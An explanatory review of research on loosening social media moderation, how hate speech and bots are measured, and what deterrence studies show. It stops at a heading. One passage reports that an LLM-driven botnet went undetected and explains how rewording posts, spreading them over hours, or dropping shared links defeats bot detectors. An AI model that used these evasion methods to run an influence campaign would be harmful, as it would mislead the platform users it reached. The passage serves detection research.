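# Looser content moderation, hate speech and bots, and what the evidence predicts for floods of AI-generated content

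## What do loosening moderation, hate speech and bots mean, and how are they measured?

Content moderation is the rules a platform sets for posts and accounts, and the detection, review and penalties it uses to enforce them. On large social networks, the rules usually cover scams, threats, sexual material and hate speech, which means attacks on people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion, sexual orientation or gender identity. The rules also cover bots, which are accounts run wholly or mostly by software. Many bots are harmless and openly labelled, but platforms ban others for spamming or posing as people.

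*The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) traces how Twitter's moderation grew between 2006 and 2022, from mostly removing posts after complaints to also using warning labels and limiting how far a post could spread. The direction changed after Elon Musk bought Twitter, later renamed X, on 27 October 2022. Most of the staff left within weeks, and the company disbanded its outside safety advisory council. Other companies followed, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that since 2024 platforms have cut moderation staff, relaxed content rules, dismantled safety teams and restricted researchers' access to data.

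### The settings of moderation

"Loosening" moderation covers several separate decisions, and a platform can change any one of them without changing the others.

| Setting | What the platform decides | An example of loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Which posts and accounts are violations | Permitting an insult that the rule used to ban |
| Detection | Whether to search for violations itself (proactive enforcement) or wait for users' reports (reactive enforcement) | Switching off automatic scanning for one kind of abuse |
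| Penalty | Whether to remove a post, label it or suspend the account | Restoring suspended accounts |
| Ranking | How far the feed spreads a post | No longer demoting borderline posts |
| Reviewing staff | How many people check flagged posts, and in which languages | Laying off reviewers |
| Account controls | Who may post and how much, through identity checks, fees or caps on new accounts | Letting new accounts post without limit |

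A platform can loosen some moderation settings while tightening others. Twitter's September 2022 policy listed removal, reduced visibility and suspension as penalties for hateful conduct. After the purchase, X adopted the slogan "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach", meaning fewer removals but less distribution. X also tightened its rule in one place and now treats "cisgender" as a slur (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025, *X under Musk's leadership*).

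Enforcement can also weaken without any change to the rules, for example if half the reviewers leave. And some settings matter far more for one problem than for another. A ban on slurs does nothing about a thousand polite accounts advertising a cryptocurrency, but a fee for new accounts might. So a study that compares a platform before and after a change of owner is nearly always comparing two bundles of settings, and it can rarely show which setting caused a difference.

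### Posted, visible and seen

A simple piece of accounting helps to keep the effects apart:

**abuse visible = abuse posted × (1 − share removed)**

The direct effect of loosening moderation depends heavily on how much the platform removed before. Suppose users write 1,000 hateful posts a day and the platform removes 20% of them, leaving 800 online. If it halves its removal rate to 10%, 900 stay up, a rise of one eighth. If it had been removing 90%, halving that rate to 45% would raise the number left online from 100 to 550.

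Moderation may also change how much abuse people post. It may deter abuse, because people expect a penalty, or displace it to another platform. If cutting the removal rate from 20% to 10% also emboldens users to write 1,300 hateful posts instead of 1,000, the number left visible rises from 800 to 1,170. An outsider who sees only that rise cannot tell how much came from weaker removal and how much from changed behaviour.

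Researchers who collect posts months after they were published miss those that have since disappeared. To get around this, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, used a snapshot of Twitter that other researchers had collected about ten minutes after each post appeared, then looked up the same posts five months later. Twitter's data did not show whether the platform or the user had deleted a post, so they could attribute only account suspensions to the platform with certainty.

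Visible abuse is still not the same as abuse that somebody reads. Researchers report three quantities, and they can move in different directions:

- the count of hateful posts;
- their prevalence, the share of all posts (or, in some reports, of all views) that violate the rule;
- exposure, how often users see them.

Suppose a platform has a million posts a day, of which 1,000 are hateful, and each hateful post is seen 100 times. A year later, automated accounts have doubled the total to two million posts a day, and 1,500 are hateful, but the feed now ranks hateful posts lower, so each gets 40 views. The number of hateful posts has risen by half, while their prevalence has fallen from 0.1% to 0.075% of all posts and exposure to them has fallen from 100,000 views to 60,000. A critic could accurately say that hate speech rose, and a company spokesman could accurately say that it fell. The fall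 in prevalence is especially misleading when machines write much of the content, because harmless filler lowers prevalence without removing any hateful posts.

Outside researchers seldom have view counts, so they estimate exposure from likes and reposts. Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the purchase of Twitter, but they could compare likes and reposts with views on posts from 2023. The rank correlation with views was 0.61 for likes and 0.37 for reposts, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Likes are therefore a usable but rough measure of exposure, and bots can like posts too.

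### Measuring hate speech

Researchers have no agreed definition of hate speech to measure against. Shahi and Majchrzak (2025), in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, reviewed 140 publications and found differing definitions of hate speech and related terms. The datasets were mostly in English, and Twitter was the main source. The most troublesome distinction is between hateful and merely offensive language. Tonneau and colleagues followed Twitter's own policy and counted a post as hateful only if it attacked a protected group or incited violence against one. They put other abuse, such as a profane rant about a referee, in a separate "offensive" category.

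The easiest method is to search for posts that contain words from a list of slurs. Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues used this method in *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023). They started with an existing word list and added words typical of 21 hateful forums on the discussion site Reddit. Three people rated each word 0, 1 or 2 for hatefulness, and the team kept those with a combined score of at least 4. They then checked how people used these words on Twitter, which left 49. Anyone can inspect and reuse such a list, but it misses every hateful post that contains none of the listed words, and it picks up posts that quote a slur to condemn it.

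The usual next step is to use a classifier, a program that scores content for a property such as hatefulness. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, was the standard choice for a decade and is due to close on 31 December 2026. It scores text from 0 to 1 for "toxicity", which roughly means rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. Toxicity differs from hate speech, and Hartmann and colleagues show that many studies switched between the two without saying so. Perspective has a separate score for "identity attack", which is closer to hate speech.

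The scores are also easy to misread. A score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of such posts are toxic, because Jigsaw scaled the scores on a test set in which half the texts were toxic, unlike on any real platform. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers. When researchers rescored one well-known collection of texts with a later version, about 10,000 of them moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Anyone who scored one year's posts with the old version and the next year's with the new one might have reported a fall in toxicity caused by the model update.

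Combining the two methods improves precision, the share of flagged items that are true violations. In the 2025 study, Hickey and colleagues collected posts that contained a slur, then dropped those with a toxicity score below 0.7 and those that looked pornographic. They read 100 random posts from before the filter and judged 44 clearly harmful. After the filter, they judged 91 out of 100 clearly harmful. These checks don't measure recall, the share of true violations that get flagged, because the sample never included hateful posts without a listed slur.

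Low recall does little damage to a comparison between two periods as long as the share of hate speech it misses stays the same. Loosening moderation could change that share, because users who had used coded words to avoid a filter may go back to plain slurs once nobody penalises them for it. The slur count would then rise faster than hate speech itself.

The errors that remain follow a pattern:

- **Reclaimed slurs.** Members of a targeted group often use the slur among themselves, and classifiers flag them for it.
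- **Quoted hate.** "This is a horrible word that should not be used" contains the horrible word.
- **Dialect and identity terms.** Perspective over-flagged African-American English, and in Jigsaw's own early tests the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic.
- **Language.** One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.
- **Implicit hate.** Classifiers miss attacks that rely on background knowledge and use no ugly words.

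Most of these errors occurred because Perspective scored short texts with no information about who wrote them, to whom, or in reply to what. The false alarms mostly harm the groups that the rules are meant to protect.

Researchers judge every other method of measuring hate speech against human annotation. Tonneau and colleagues had three trained native speakers label each of 540,000 posts and took the majority label. The first author then reviewed every post that at least one annotator had called hateful. Agreement among the annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the standard itself is somewhat unreliable. Annotation is also expensive because hate speech is rare. A random sample of 30,000 posts in one language contains only about 90 hateful ones, too few for fine comparisons.

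### The base-rate problem

That rarity causes a second difficulty, which affects removal and measurement alike. Take the figure of 0.29%, the average share of hateful posts that Tonneau and colleagues found across eight languages on Twitter in September 2022. Imagine a classifier that catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. Run it on 100,000 posts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
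|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 261 | 29 | 290 |
| Not hateful | 997 | 98,713 | 99,710 |
| Total | 1,258 | 98,742 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,258 flagged posts, 261 are hateful, a precision of about 21%. The classifier is not a bad one. Harmless posts simply outnumber hateful ones by more than 300 to one, so 1% of them is a bigger pile than 90% of the hateful posts. In general, if *p* is the true share of hateful posts, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged, then

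precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

On a test set where half the posts are hateful, this same classifier has a precision of 99%. This is one reason published accuracy figures tend to look better than performance on a live platform. To reach even 50% precision at a prevalence of 0.29%, the false-flag rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.26%.

In the example, a platform that removed everything the classifier flagged would take down nearly four harmless posts for each hateful one. The classifier is much more useful for triage, in which the platform ranks posts by classifier score so that human reviewers see the most likely violations first and make the final decision. The reviewers would read 1,258 posts and find 261 hateful ones, compared with 290 if they read all 100,000. The number of reviewers is therefore one of the settings of moderation, even when software does the searching.

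A researcher who counts flags would estimate the share of hate speech at 1.26%, more than four times the true figure. If hate speech grew by half, flags would grow by only about 10%, because most flags are false alarms and their number would barely change. An unfiltered classifier count can therefore overstate the level of hate speech and understate a change in it.

### Measuring bots

Bots are harder to measure than hate speech because outsiders can read a post, even if they disagree about how to classify it, but they cannot see who or what operates an account. An inauthentic account misrepresents who runs it or why, and it may be a bot or a paid person. Many accounts mix the two, with a person writing some posts and software scheduling others. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) sorts detection methods by whether they examine a single account, the content,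 or a whole campaign.

The usual tool for judging whether a single Twitter account is a bot has been Botometer, from Indiana University. It collects about a thousand features of an account, including details of its profile, contacts, wording and the timing of its posts. It then compares them with those of accounts already labelled as bot or human, and returns a score from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 5, depending on the version. There is no official cutoff for calling an account a bot. Studies have used anything from 2.5 to 4 on the 0-to-5 scale, according to *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026). Lowering the cutoff catches more bots but also mislabels more people as bots.

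Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, argue that estimating how common bots are by counting the accounts that score above a cutoff is circular. Where the scores of bots and humans overlap, a sensible cutoff depends on how common bots are, which is what the study set out to find. An earlier study estimated that 9.9% of the followers of German political parties were bots in 2017. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated it in 2019 with the same cutoff and got 51.8%, and with the more common cutoff of 2.5 they got 67%. In April 2018, Botometer classed 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. A year later the figure was 0.4%, possibly because the developers had added those accounts to the training data as examples of humans.

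Gallwitz and Kreil then inspected by hand hundreds of accounts flagged in such studies and found no social bots, meaning automated accounts that pose as people to sway opinion. This is strong evidence of false alarms but weaker evidence that such bots are rare, since a good one would also pass a hand inspection.

Bot detectors that score above 90% on standard datasets do badly on new data, according to *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023). On most of the standard datasets, a few simple rules did nearly as well as the sophisticated tools. The detectors had largely learned how each dataset's makers gathered and labelled their accounts.

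In their 2023 audit, Hickey and colleagues describe further problems with before-and-after comparisons. Botometer scores an account as it is on the day of the query, rather than as it was when it posted. It cannot score accounts that the platform has since banned, so the sample for the earlier period may be missing its worst bots. The average score also rises if human users leave, even if no new bots arrive. Botometer stopped working in mid-2023, after Twitter restricted access to its data. Elmas (2026) reports in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* that it came back in September 2024 to provide past scores.

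Campaign-level methods look for accounts that behave too much alike, whether or not humans run them. In their 2025 study, Hickey and colleagues used three tests: posts with the same three or more hashtags in the same order, unusually similar sets of reposts, and activity in the same half-hour slots. These results also depend heavily on the cutoff. When they counted the most similar 0.5% of account pairs as coordinated, the timing test flagged 48% of all active accounts, which is hardly credible. At 0.1%, it flagged 21%. They had no ground truth to check against, so they chose the stricter cutoff after looking at the accounts. One of the clusters posted near-identical messages about the Korean pop group BTS, a pattern that either devoted fans or a spam operation can produce.

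Platforms can identify fake accounts better than outsiders can because they see login and payment data. Outsiders lack that data, so they can't easily check the platforms' estimates. In 2022 Musk cited Twitter's estimate as his reason for trying to back out of buying the company. Some researchers use lists of suspended accounts as a substitute for the true set of fake accounts, but those lists include only the accounts the platform caught.

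Language models make bots harder to detect. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) points out that older bots were clumsy and repetitive because their operators used templates, not because they were automated. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) described an early case, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently posted text from ChatGPT. Botometer flagged almost none of them. The researchers found the network only because some accounts had accidentally posted the chatbot's refusal messages and because the accounts kept linking to the same three websites.

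In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) made up for the lack of confirmed examples of bots by planting their own. They took real messages from up to 195 public channels on the messaging service Telegram, added invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels written by a language model, and tested whether detectors could pick out the additions. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a planted channel above an ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A search for identical text scored 1 when the channels copied one another, but only 0.36 to 0.53 when the model reworded each post. A test for simultaneous posting fell from about 0.96 to about 0.5 when the posts were spread over six hours. The test for shared links failed when the channels dropped their shared link, and an operator can make any of these changes for free.

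Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better than comparing their wording. It found every campaign in which each channel posted the message four times a day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. It failed when each channel made only one vague claim a day. In those cases, at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign.

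## Does stricter moderation change what people post?

Removing more posts leaves less abuse online even if nobody behaves differently. It is harder to establish whether people also write less of it. They might write less because deleted insults draw no angry replies, warnings make the people who receive them more careful, the worst offenders leave, or onlookers stop thinking of abuse as normal.

Platforms seldom test the effect of stricter moderation with a simple experiment, because they would have to deliberately leave some people's threats online. Researchers have instead studied a new law, the cutoffs inside an automated moderation system, and software that hides posts from readers. Almost all of this evidence concerns tightening moderation.

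### Fining platforms for leaving hate speech online

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, became law in October 2017, and its penalties took effect in January 2018. It threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful posts within 24 hours of a user's report. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, collected 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 containing the German word for "refugee" and scored them with Perspective API. They then compared the users whom the law was most likely to affect with everyone else:

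**toxicity of a tweet = user's usual level + that day's level + θ × (toxic user, after the law)**

Here θ is the extra change among toxic users, after adjusting for how each person normally writes and how heated each day was.

The researchers defined "toxic users" in two ways. Among the quarter of users whose earlier tweets were most toxic, toxicity fell by 0.073, or 19% of the average score before the law. Among followers of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that campaigned against refugees, it fell by about 5%. A drop of 0.073 reflects a change in tone more than in opinion, roughly the difference between demanding that "refugee scum" leave Germany and demanding that "these refugees" leave.

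The 19% estimate is probably too high, and an effect of a few per cent fits the evidence better. The researchers picked those users because their earlier tweets had scored badly, and people picked during an unusually angry spell tend to look calmer afterwards, with or without the law. The AfD comparison largely avoids this problem because it sorts users by whom they followed. An earlier study by Andres and Slivko, which Jiménez Durán and colleagues cite, compared Germany with Austria and found a fall of about 2.5% in the monthly volume of hateful tweets on migration and religion.

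Even that effect may not reflect a change in what people posted. The Twitter data contained only tweets that had survived removal, and the company removed at least 50,000 under the law in 2018. If it deleted the most toxic tweets and users kept posting as before, the average toxicity of the remaining tweets would still fall. Jiménez Durán and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of removal from that of deterrence. The law doesn't seem to have silenced the toxic users, who posted more surviving tweets about refugees after it than before.

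After Facebook began removing vaccine misinformation, the toxicity of engagement on anti-vaccine pages fell by 16%, while pro-vaccine pages showed no detectable change, according to *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022). This pattern, too, could result from removing the most toxic material, even if people didn't change what they posted.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues also looked for effects offline, where deleted tweets can't distort the count. They used records of 10,080 anti-refugee incidents, mostly damage to refugees' homes. After the law, incidents fell 1% further for each standard deviation increase in a municipality's AfD Facebook followers per head. Attacks had peaked in early 2016, well before the law, so the result holds only if attacks in places with many and few AfD followers would otherwise have followed parallel trends. The trends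 before the law support that assumption. A separate comparison of Germany with a weighted mix of 21 other countries suggested that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes of all kinds a year.

The estimated effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, which suggests the law made it harder to organise attacks online. The law doesn't seem to have changed what people believed, because surveys of the same people in 2016 and 2018 showed no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees compared with those of non-users.

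### Deleting a comment and warning its author

To separate moderation's deterrent effect from the effect of removing posts, researchers need to track what people post after they are penalized. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) does this using 412 million Facebook comments that American adults posted in English between June and August 2022. Cheng worked for Facebook's owner, Meta. The study covers the rule against violence and incitement, so its results apply to hate speech only by analogy.

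Facebook's software scores each comment for how likely it is to break that rule. Above one cutoff, it hides the comment unless readers choose to display all comments. Above a higher cutoff, it deletes the comment, warns the author, and suspends repeat offenders for a day. A comment just above a cutoff is practically the same as one just below it, so if authors' later behaviour changes abruptly at the cutoff, the penalty is very probably the cause.

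The cutoffs are not perfectly sharp, because a user's report can bring down a comment that scored below one, and other systems can spare a comment that scored above it. The researchers corrected for this by dividing one jump by another:

**effect of a deletion = jump in later violations ÷ jump in the chance of deletion**

Suppose crossing the cutoff raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and authors went on to commit an average of 0.06 fewer violations each. Each deletion would then prevent an average of 0.12 violations.

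The results below are for people with no recent violation, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. In these results, "violations" are later comments that Facebook hid or deleted.

| Period after the deletion | Change in violations per author | Change in all comments and posts per author |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −0.12 (−0.15 to −0.08) | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| 14 days | −0.14 (−0.20 to −0.09) | −5.7 (−9.3 to −2.2) |
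| 21 days | −0.20 (−0.27 to −0.12) | −4.0 (−9.4 to 1.5) |
| 28 days | −0.19 (−0.29 to −0.09) | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) |

Authors just below the cutoff averaged 0.23 violations and 13 comments in the first week. Relative to those averages, a deletion with a warning roughly halved violations and cut overall activity by about a third, so part of the fall in violations came from people posting less. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that users gradually went back to posting as much as before while breaking the rules less often. The estimates are consistent with this, although the interval around the 28-day estimate for activity is very wide.

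They also describe the effect on violations as long-lasting, which needs a qualification. The counts are running totals, so a deterrent that stayed equally strong would keep adding to them. Four weeks at the first week's rate would come to 0.47 fewer violations, and the actual figure was 0.19. Most of the effect seems to have come in the first week. Authors didn't make up for it later with extra violations, but the warning probably wore off. (The comparison is rough, because fewer users had four full weeks of data.)

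Repeat offenders, who also got the one-day suspension, responded about as strongly, with 0.28 fewer violations over 28 days. All these numbers count only what Facebook's own systems caught, so a user who responded to a warning by wording threats to avoid detection would appear to have improved.

Hiding a comment had no detectable effect. For first-time offenders, the estimated change after a week was +0.007 violations, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.026. That interval is narrow and around zero, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the result.

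Facebook told people when it deleted their comments but not when it hid them, and Grüning and Katsaros (2026) argue in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* that this difference explains the result. A person tempted to post a threat weighs the satisfaction of posting it against the perceived chance of getting caught, multiplied by the severity of the penalty. A warning raises that perceived chance immediately, but silent filtering leaves it unchanged even if the platform now catches every such comment, because the person still sees their comment in the thread. They might eventually notice a lack of replies, but threats often get no reply anyway.

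The Facebook data can't prove this, because hiding and deletion differ in other ways too. The software hides milder comments than it deletes, and a deletion carries the threat of suspension. But other experiments suggest that a message can work without any removal. Grüning and Katsaros describe an earlier Twitter trial, which Katsaros worked on, that asked people to reconsider an offensive reply before sending it. Fewer people sent the reply, and those who were asked also posted fewer offensive tweets afterwards. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite Reddit research in which explaining a removal to the author reduced later rule-breaking. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Yildirim and others, on warning Twitter users that they risked suspension, among its evidence for the claim that moderation can reduce hate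 or improve compliance.

### Effects on bystanders

Deleting one person's comment on Facebook also changed what other people wrote. In threads with 20 or fewer earlier comments, a deletion reduced later violations by 0.95, from an average of 1.5 in similar threads just below the cutoff for deletion. When Horta Ribeiro and colleagues excluded comments by the person whose comment was deleted, the reduction was still 0.88. They found no clear effect in longer threads, but those estimates are too imprecise to conclude much from.

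The fall in violations is more likely to have happened because the warned author stopped provoking people than because moderation taught bystanders what is acceptable. Facebook doesn't tell other readers when it deletes a comment, so they had nothing to learn from. It had also generally already hidden the comments just below the deletion cutoff, so most readers wouldn't have seen those either. The threads had 13 fewer comments out of about 28, so much of the fall in violations may be due to arguments ending early.

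Jahani and colleagues tested norms more directly, because their experiment removed no posts. They identified 73,136 Nigerian users of X who had posted, reposted or liked at least two posts attacking an ethnic group. For 20 weeks they paid for adverts aimed at half of these users, with a 42-second video in which Nigerian celebrities promoted better relations between groups. The targeted half posted 2.5% fewer hateful posts than the control half. X delivered an advert to only 45.8% of the targeted users, and the researchers estimate a fall of 5.5% among those who received one.

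The treated users also posted 4.6% less overall, so hate speech did not fall as a share of what they wrote. The campaign may have discouraged posting in general more than it discouraged hate speech in particular. The reduction was concentrated among the less hateful half of the users, and the more hateful half showed no significant change. Together with the unchanged attitudes in Germany, these results make changed norms the least well supported of the four explanations.

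The campaign also affected the accounts whose posts the treated users used to share. The more of an account's audience had been eligible for the adverts, the fewer reposts its hateful posts got, even from people outside the experiment. Jahani and colleagues estimate an average reduction of roughly 53%, but they get that number by scaling up a small effect per percentage point, measured on 400 accounts, so it is much less certain than the 2.5%. They suspect X's ranking system responded to the lower engagement by showing those posts to fewer people.

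### Hiding abuse from readers

If abuse is contagious, a platform could reduce it by showing people less of it, without warning anyone. Grüning and Katsaros tested this in two trials on Nextdoor, where people join with their real name and address to talk to their neighbours. Nextdoor built the filters and supplied the data, and the researchers controlled the analysis. Each trial had 100,000 users, split equally between a filtered group and a control group.

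The 2022 trial covered comments in the United States. Nextdoor hid a comment from the filtered group if a member had reported it as hurtful and a model predicted that volunteer moderators would vote to remove it. Users could switch the filter off, but hardly any did. The filter cut views of offensive comments by only 12%, because people had usually read a comment before somebody reported it. Grüning and Katsaros found no significant difference over the next 30 days on any of 11 other measures, including visits, posts written and offensive comments written.

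The second trial began in November 2023 and removed that delay. Nextdoor scored posts and comments almost as soon as members wrote them and hid any with a Perspective toxicity score of 0.70 or more from the filtered group's newsfeed. Members came from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, and views of offensive comments by about 70%. Over 60 days, the two groups again visited, read and wrote about the same amount, and the filtered group wrote no fewer offensive posts or comments. The only significant difference was in the comments the filtered group read, which were very slightly less toxic on average.

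These trials rule out a big effect on how much people use the site. They are less conclusive about how much abuse people write, because so few Nextdoor users write any. The trials could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 standard deviations. For offensive comments in the second trial, that is roughly 0.001 comments per user, compared with an average of 0.002, so the trial could easily have missed a fall of a quarter or a third.

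Grüning and Katsaros add a Bayesian test, which can in principle show positive support for "no effect". It adds little, because they ran it on random samples of only 1,000 users, and in the second trial it also supported "no effect" on views of offensive comments, even though the filter had plainly reduced them.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, found that hiding abuse changed how people wrote. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through adverts on Twitter, to install a browser extension. For two weeks it only recorded what they saw and did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks it kept recording, and for about half the participants, chosen at random, it also hid every post, comment and reply with a toxicity score above 0.3. The researchers never told participants that the extension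 was meant to hide toxic content.

The average toxicity of what treated users wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, with no clear change on YouTube. The extension didn't hide anything they wrote, so the change must have come from what they read. The Facebook estimate is imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size, but the Twitter estimate is more precise.

The two experiments look contradictory until one compares how much each of them hid.

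| | Nextdoor, second trial | Browser extension |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 742 |
| Toxicity cutoff | 0.70 | 0.3 |
| Offending share of what users would have seen | about 0.13% | 6.6% |
| Effect on the toxicity of what users read | fell 4.8%, against 2.6% in the control group (comments) | 73% lower than in the control group |
| Measure of users' own abuse | number of offensive posts and comments | average toxicity of everything they wrote |
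| Result | no detectable change | down 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter |

Nextdoor removed nearly all offensive posts, but these had made up only about one in 1,700 of the posts users viewed before the trial. The extension removed about fifty times as large a share of what people read, including much that was merely rude, and changed the whole tone of their feeds. The difference in how much was removed is the simplest explanation for the different results.

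The choice of measure probably matters too. An average toxicity score reflects small changes in tone across all posts, while a count of offensive posts includes only the rare extremes. The platforms also differ. Much abuse on Twitter comes from arguments between strangers, and people who never see an insult can't reply with one. The treated users also opened fewer comment sections, 24% fewer on Facebook and 13% fewer on Twitter, which gave them fewer chances to join in. On Nextdoor, neighbours post under their real names, so they have other reasons to be polite. The two groups there also talked to each other, so any calming effect would have spread to the control group and made the difference look smaller.

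A hate speech rule changes what the average user sees by an amount closer to the change on Nextdoor than to the extension's. Tonneau and colleagues found that only 0.29% of Twitter posts were hateful, so removing or restoring them would barely alter most people's feeds. But some people see far more abuse than average. The extension's effect on users' own writing was significantly stronger among those whose feeds were initially more toxic than the median. If seeing more abuse after moderation loosens leads people to post more of it, the effect is probably strongest among those whose feeds are already full of abuse.

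Neither experiment tests how silent filtering affects the people whose posts it hides. Nextdoor assigned users to the two groups as readers. Users in the filtered group didn't see an offensive post and users in the control group did, whichever group its author was in, so authors in both groups faced identical moderation. Grüning and Katsaros present their result as further evidence that silent filtering fails to deter, but the Facebook cutoffs are better evidence for that, because there the software hid the author's own comments.

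### Bans and departures

A ban removes the author as well as the post. In 2015 Reddit closed several well-known hateful forums. According to Grüning and Katsaros, a 2017 study by Chandrasekharan and others found less hate speech among the users who stayed on Reddit. Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues review this and later research on bans in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026). They report that many of the affected users leave or become less toxic, while smaller groups may become more toxic for a time.

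Closing a forum simultaneously scatters the audience that rewarded hateful posts, warns everyone else and drives some members away. Banning a prominent person also has several effects at once. After Twitter suspended Donald Trump's account in January 2021, his followers became less toxic and less active than other users. They no longer saw his posts in their feeds, but they also knew that Twitter had suspended him. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point out that a study of the suspension can't show which of these mattered.

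People can also post less abuse because they spend less time on the platform. The browser extension cut time on Facebook by 9% and the number of adverts people saw there by 27%. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a large experiment in India, found that users shared fewer toxic posts more because they viewed fewer posts than because they became less likely to share toxic ones. A platform that measures only the number of toxic posts could therefore mistake a fall in use for a change in what users are willing to share.

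Stricter moderation can also attract people. Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared traffic to Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube with traffic to Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia, in Germany and 35 other countries. After NetzDG, the number of people using the four regulated platforms in Germany rose by about 8% relative to the comparison sites and countries. This is consistent with the extension experiment, because toxic posts may hold the attention of existing users and still put others off joining.

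### Displacement to other sites

Tessa and colleagues note that restrictions and bans on Reddit can lead users to carry on the same behaviour on other sites. Hickey and colleagues cite warnings that such migration makes fringe platforms more hateful. One study they cite, by Horta Ribeiro and others in 2021, is about the Reddit communities r/The_Donald and r/Incels.

Closing a forum can reduce the total amount of hate speech even if the members who move elsewhere become more hateful. In a hypothetical forum, 1,000 members each write 10 hateful posts a week, or 10,000 in total. After the platform closes the forum, 600 members stay on the platform and cut down to 2 hateful posts a week each, 250 stop posting, and 150 move to a fringe site, where they each write 20 a week. A study of the fringe site alone would find that hate speech had risen, since the migrants write twice as many hateful posts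 as before. But the total across both sites is now 1,200 + 3,000 = 4,200 a week, less than half of what it was. It would return to 10,000 only if each migrant wrote about 59 hateful posts a week.

So the total depends mainly on how many people migrate, and a study that follows only the migrants overstates the damage. Migration also changes who sees the posts. On a fringe site, fewer of the people under attack will see them, but the members who moved may encourage one another with nobody to object.

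The browser extension provides figures on displacement, though for reading rather than posting. Treated users spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites where the extension hid nothing, a rise of 22%. They spent about 47 minutes a day on the three filtered platforms. Even if the other sites were twice as toxic as those platforms were without the filter, the extra time would have restored only about 8% of users' former exposure. The filter had made what they read 73% less toxic, so displacement offset only a small part of its effect.

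The evidence from NetzDG can't show whether stricter moderation drives users to other networks. The law covered the biggest social networks at the same time, so users couldn't avoid it by moving from Facebook to Twitter, and the traffic comparison left out the small networks where the angriest users might have gone.

### Why loosening may not simply reverse these effects

These studies measured how people behaved after moderation increased or their exposure to abuse fell. Twitter after October 2022 is the obvious case of the opposite, but Hickey and colleagues caution that their before-and-after comparison can't prove what caused the change.

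The Facebook result is the easiest to apply to looser moderation, at least for a small change. If Facebook raised its deletion cutoff slightly, the comments it stopped deleting would be the ones the study measured. For every 1,000 such comments by first-time offenders, those users would commit about 190 more violations over the next four weeks because they had received no warning. This would add roughly a fifth to the direct effect of leaving the 1,000 comments up. It could add more in short threads, where each deletion prevented about one later violation.

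People could respond faster and more strongly to a large, public loosening than to a tightening. Users find out that a platform has become stricter one at a time, when they receive a warning, but they can all learn from the news on the same day that it has become more lenient. A loosening may therefore also change the behaviour of people who had never received a warning, a group the Facebook study doesn't cover.

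Other differences have the opposite effect. About 75% of the effect of the Nigerian campaign persisted in the four months after the adverts stopped, so people who learned to hold back may keep doing so for a while under laxer rules. Some banned users will have settled elsewhere and won't return when the platform restores their accounts. People who left because of abuse may also stay away, even if the platform later tightens its rules.

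How much loosening moderation changes both deterrence and removal depends on how strictly the platform enforced its rules before. If it acted on only a small share of hateful posts, most of their authors never received a warning, so loosening would reduce deterrence only slightly.

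## How much hate speech did a large platform remove before the rules were loosened?

Twitter's transparency reports couldn't show what share of hate speech the company removed before Musk bought it, because they counted only removals.

The best estimate comes from the audit by Tonneau and colleagues. They started with all 375 million public tweets posted on 21 September 2022, about five weeks before the purchase. They excluded reposts and drew samples for eight languages and for four countries where people mostly tweet in English. For each of these twelve groups, they took 30,000 tweets at random, plus 15,000 chosen with probability proportional to the likes, replies and reposts each had received in its first ten minutes. Annotators labelled all 540,000 sampled tweets, and in February 2023 the researchers checked which were still online.

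### What had disappeared after five months

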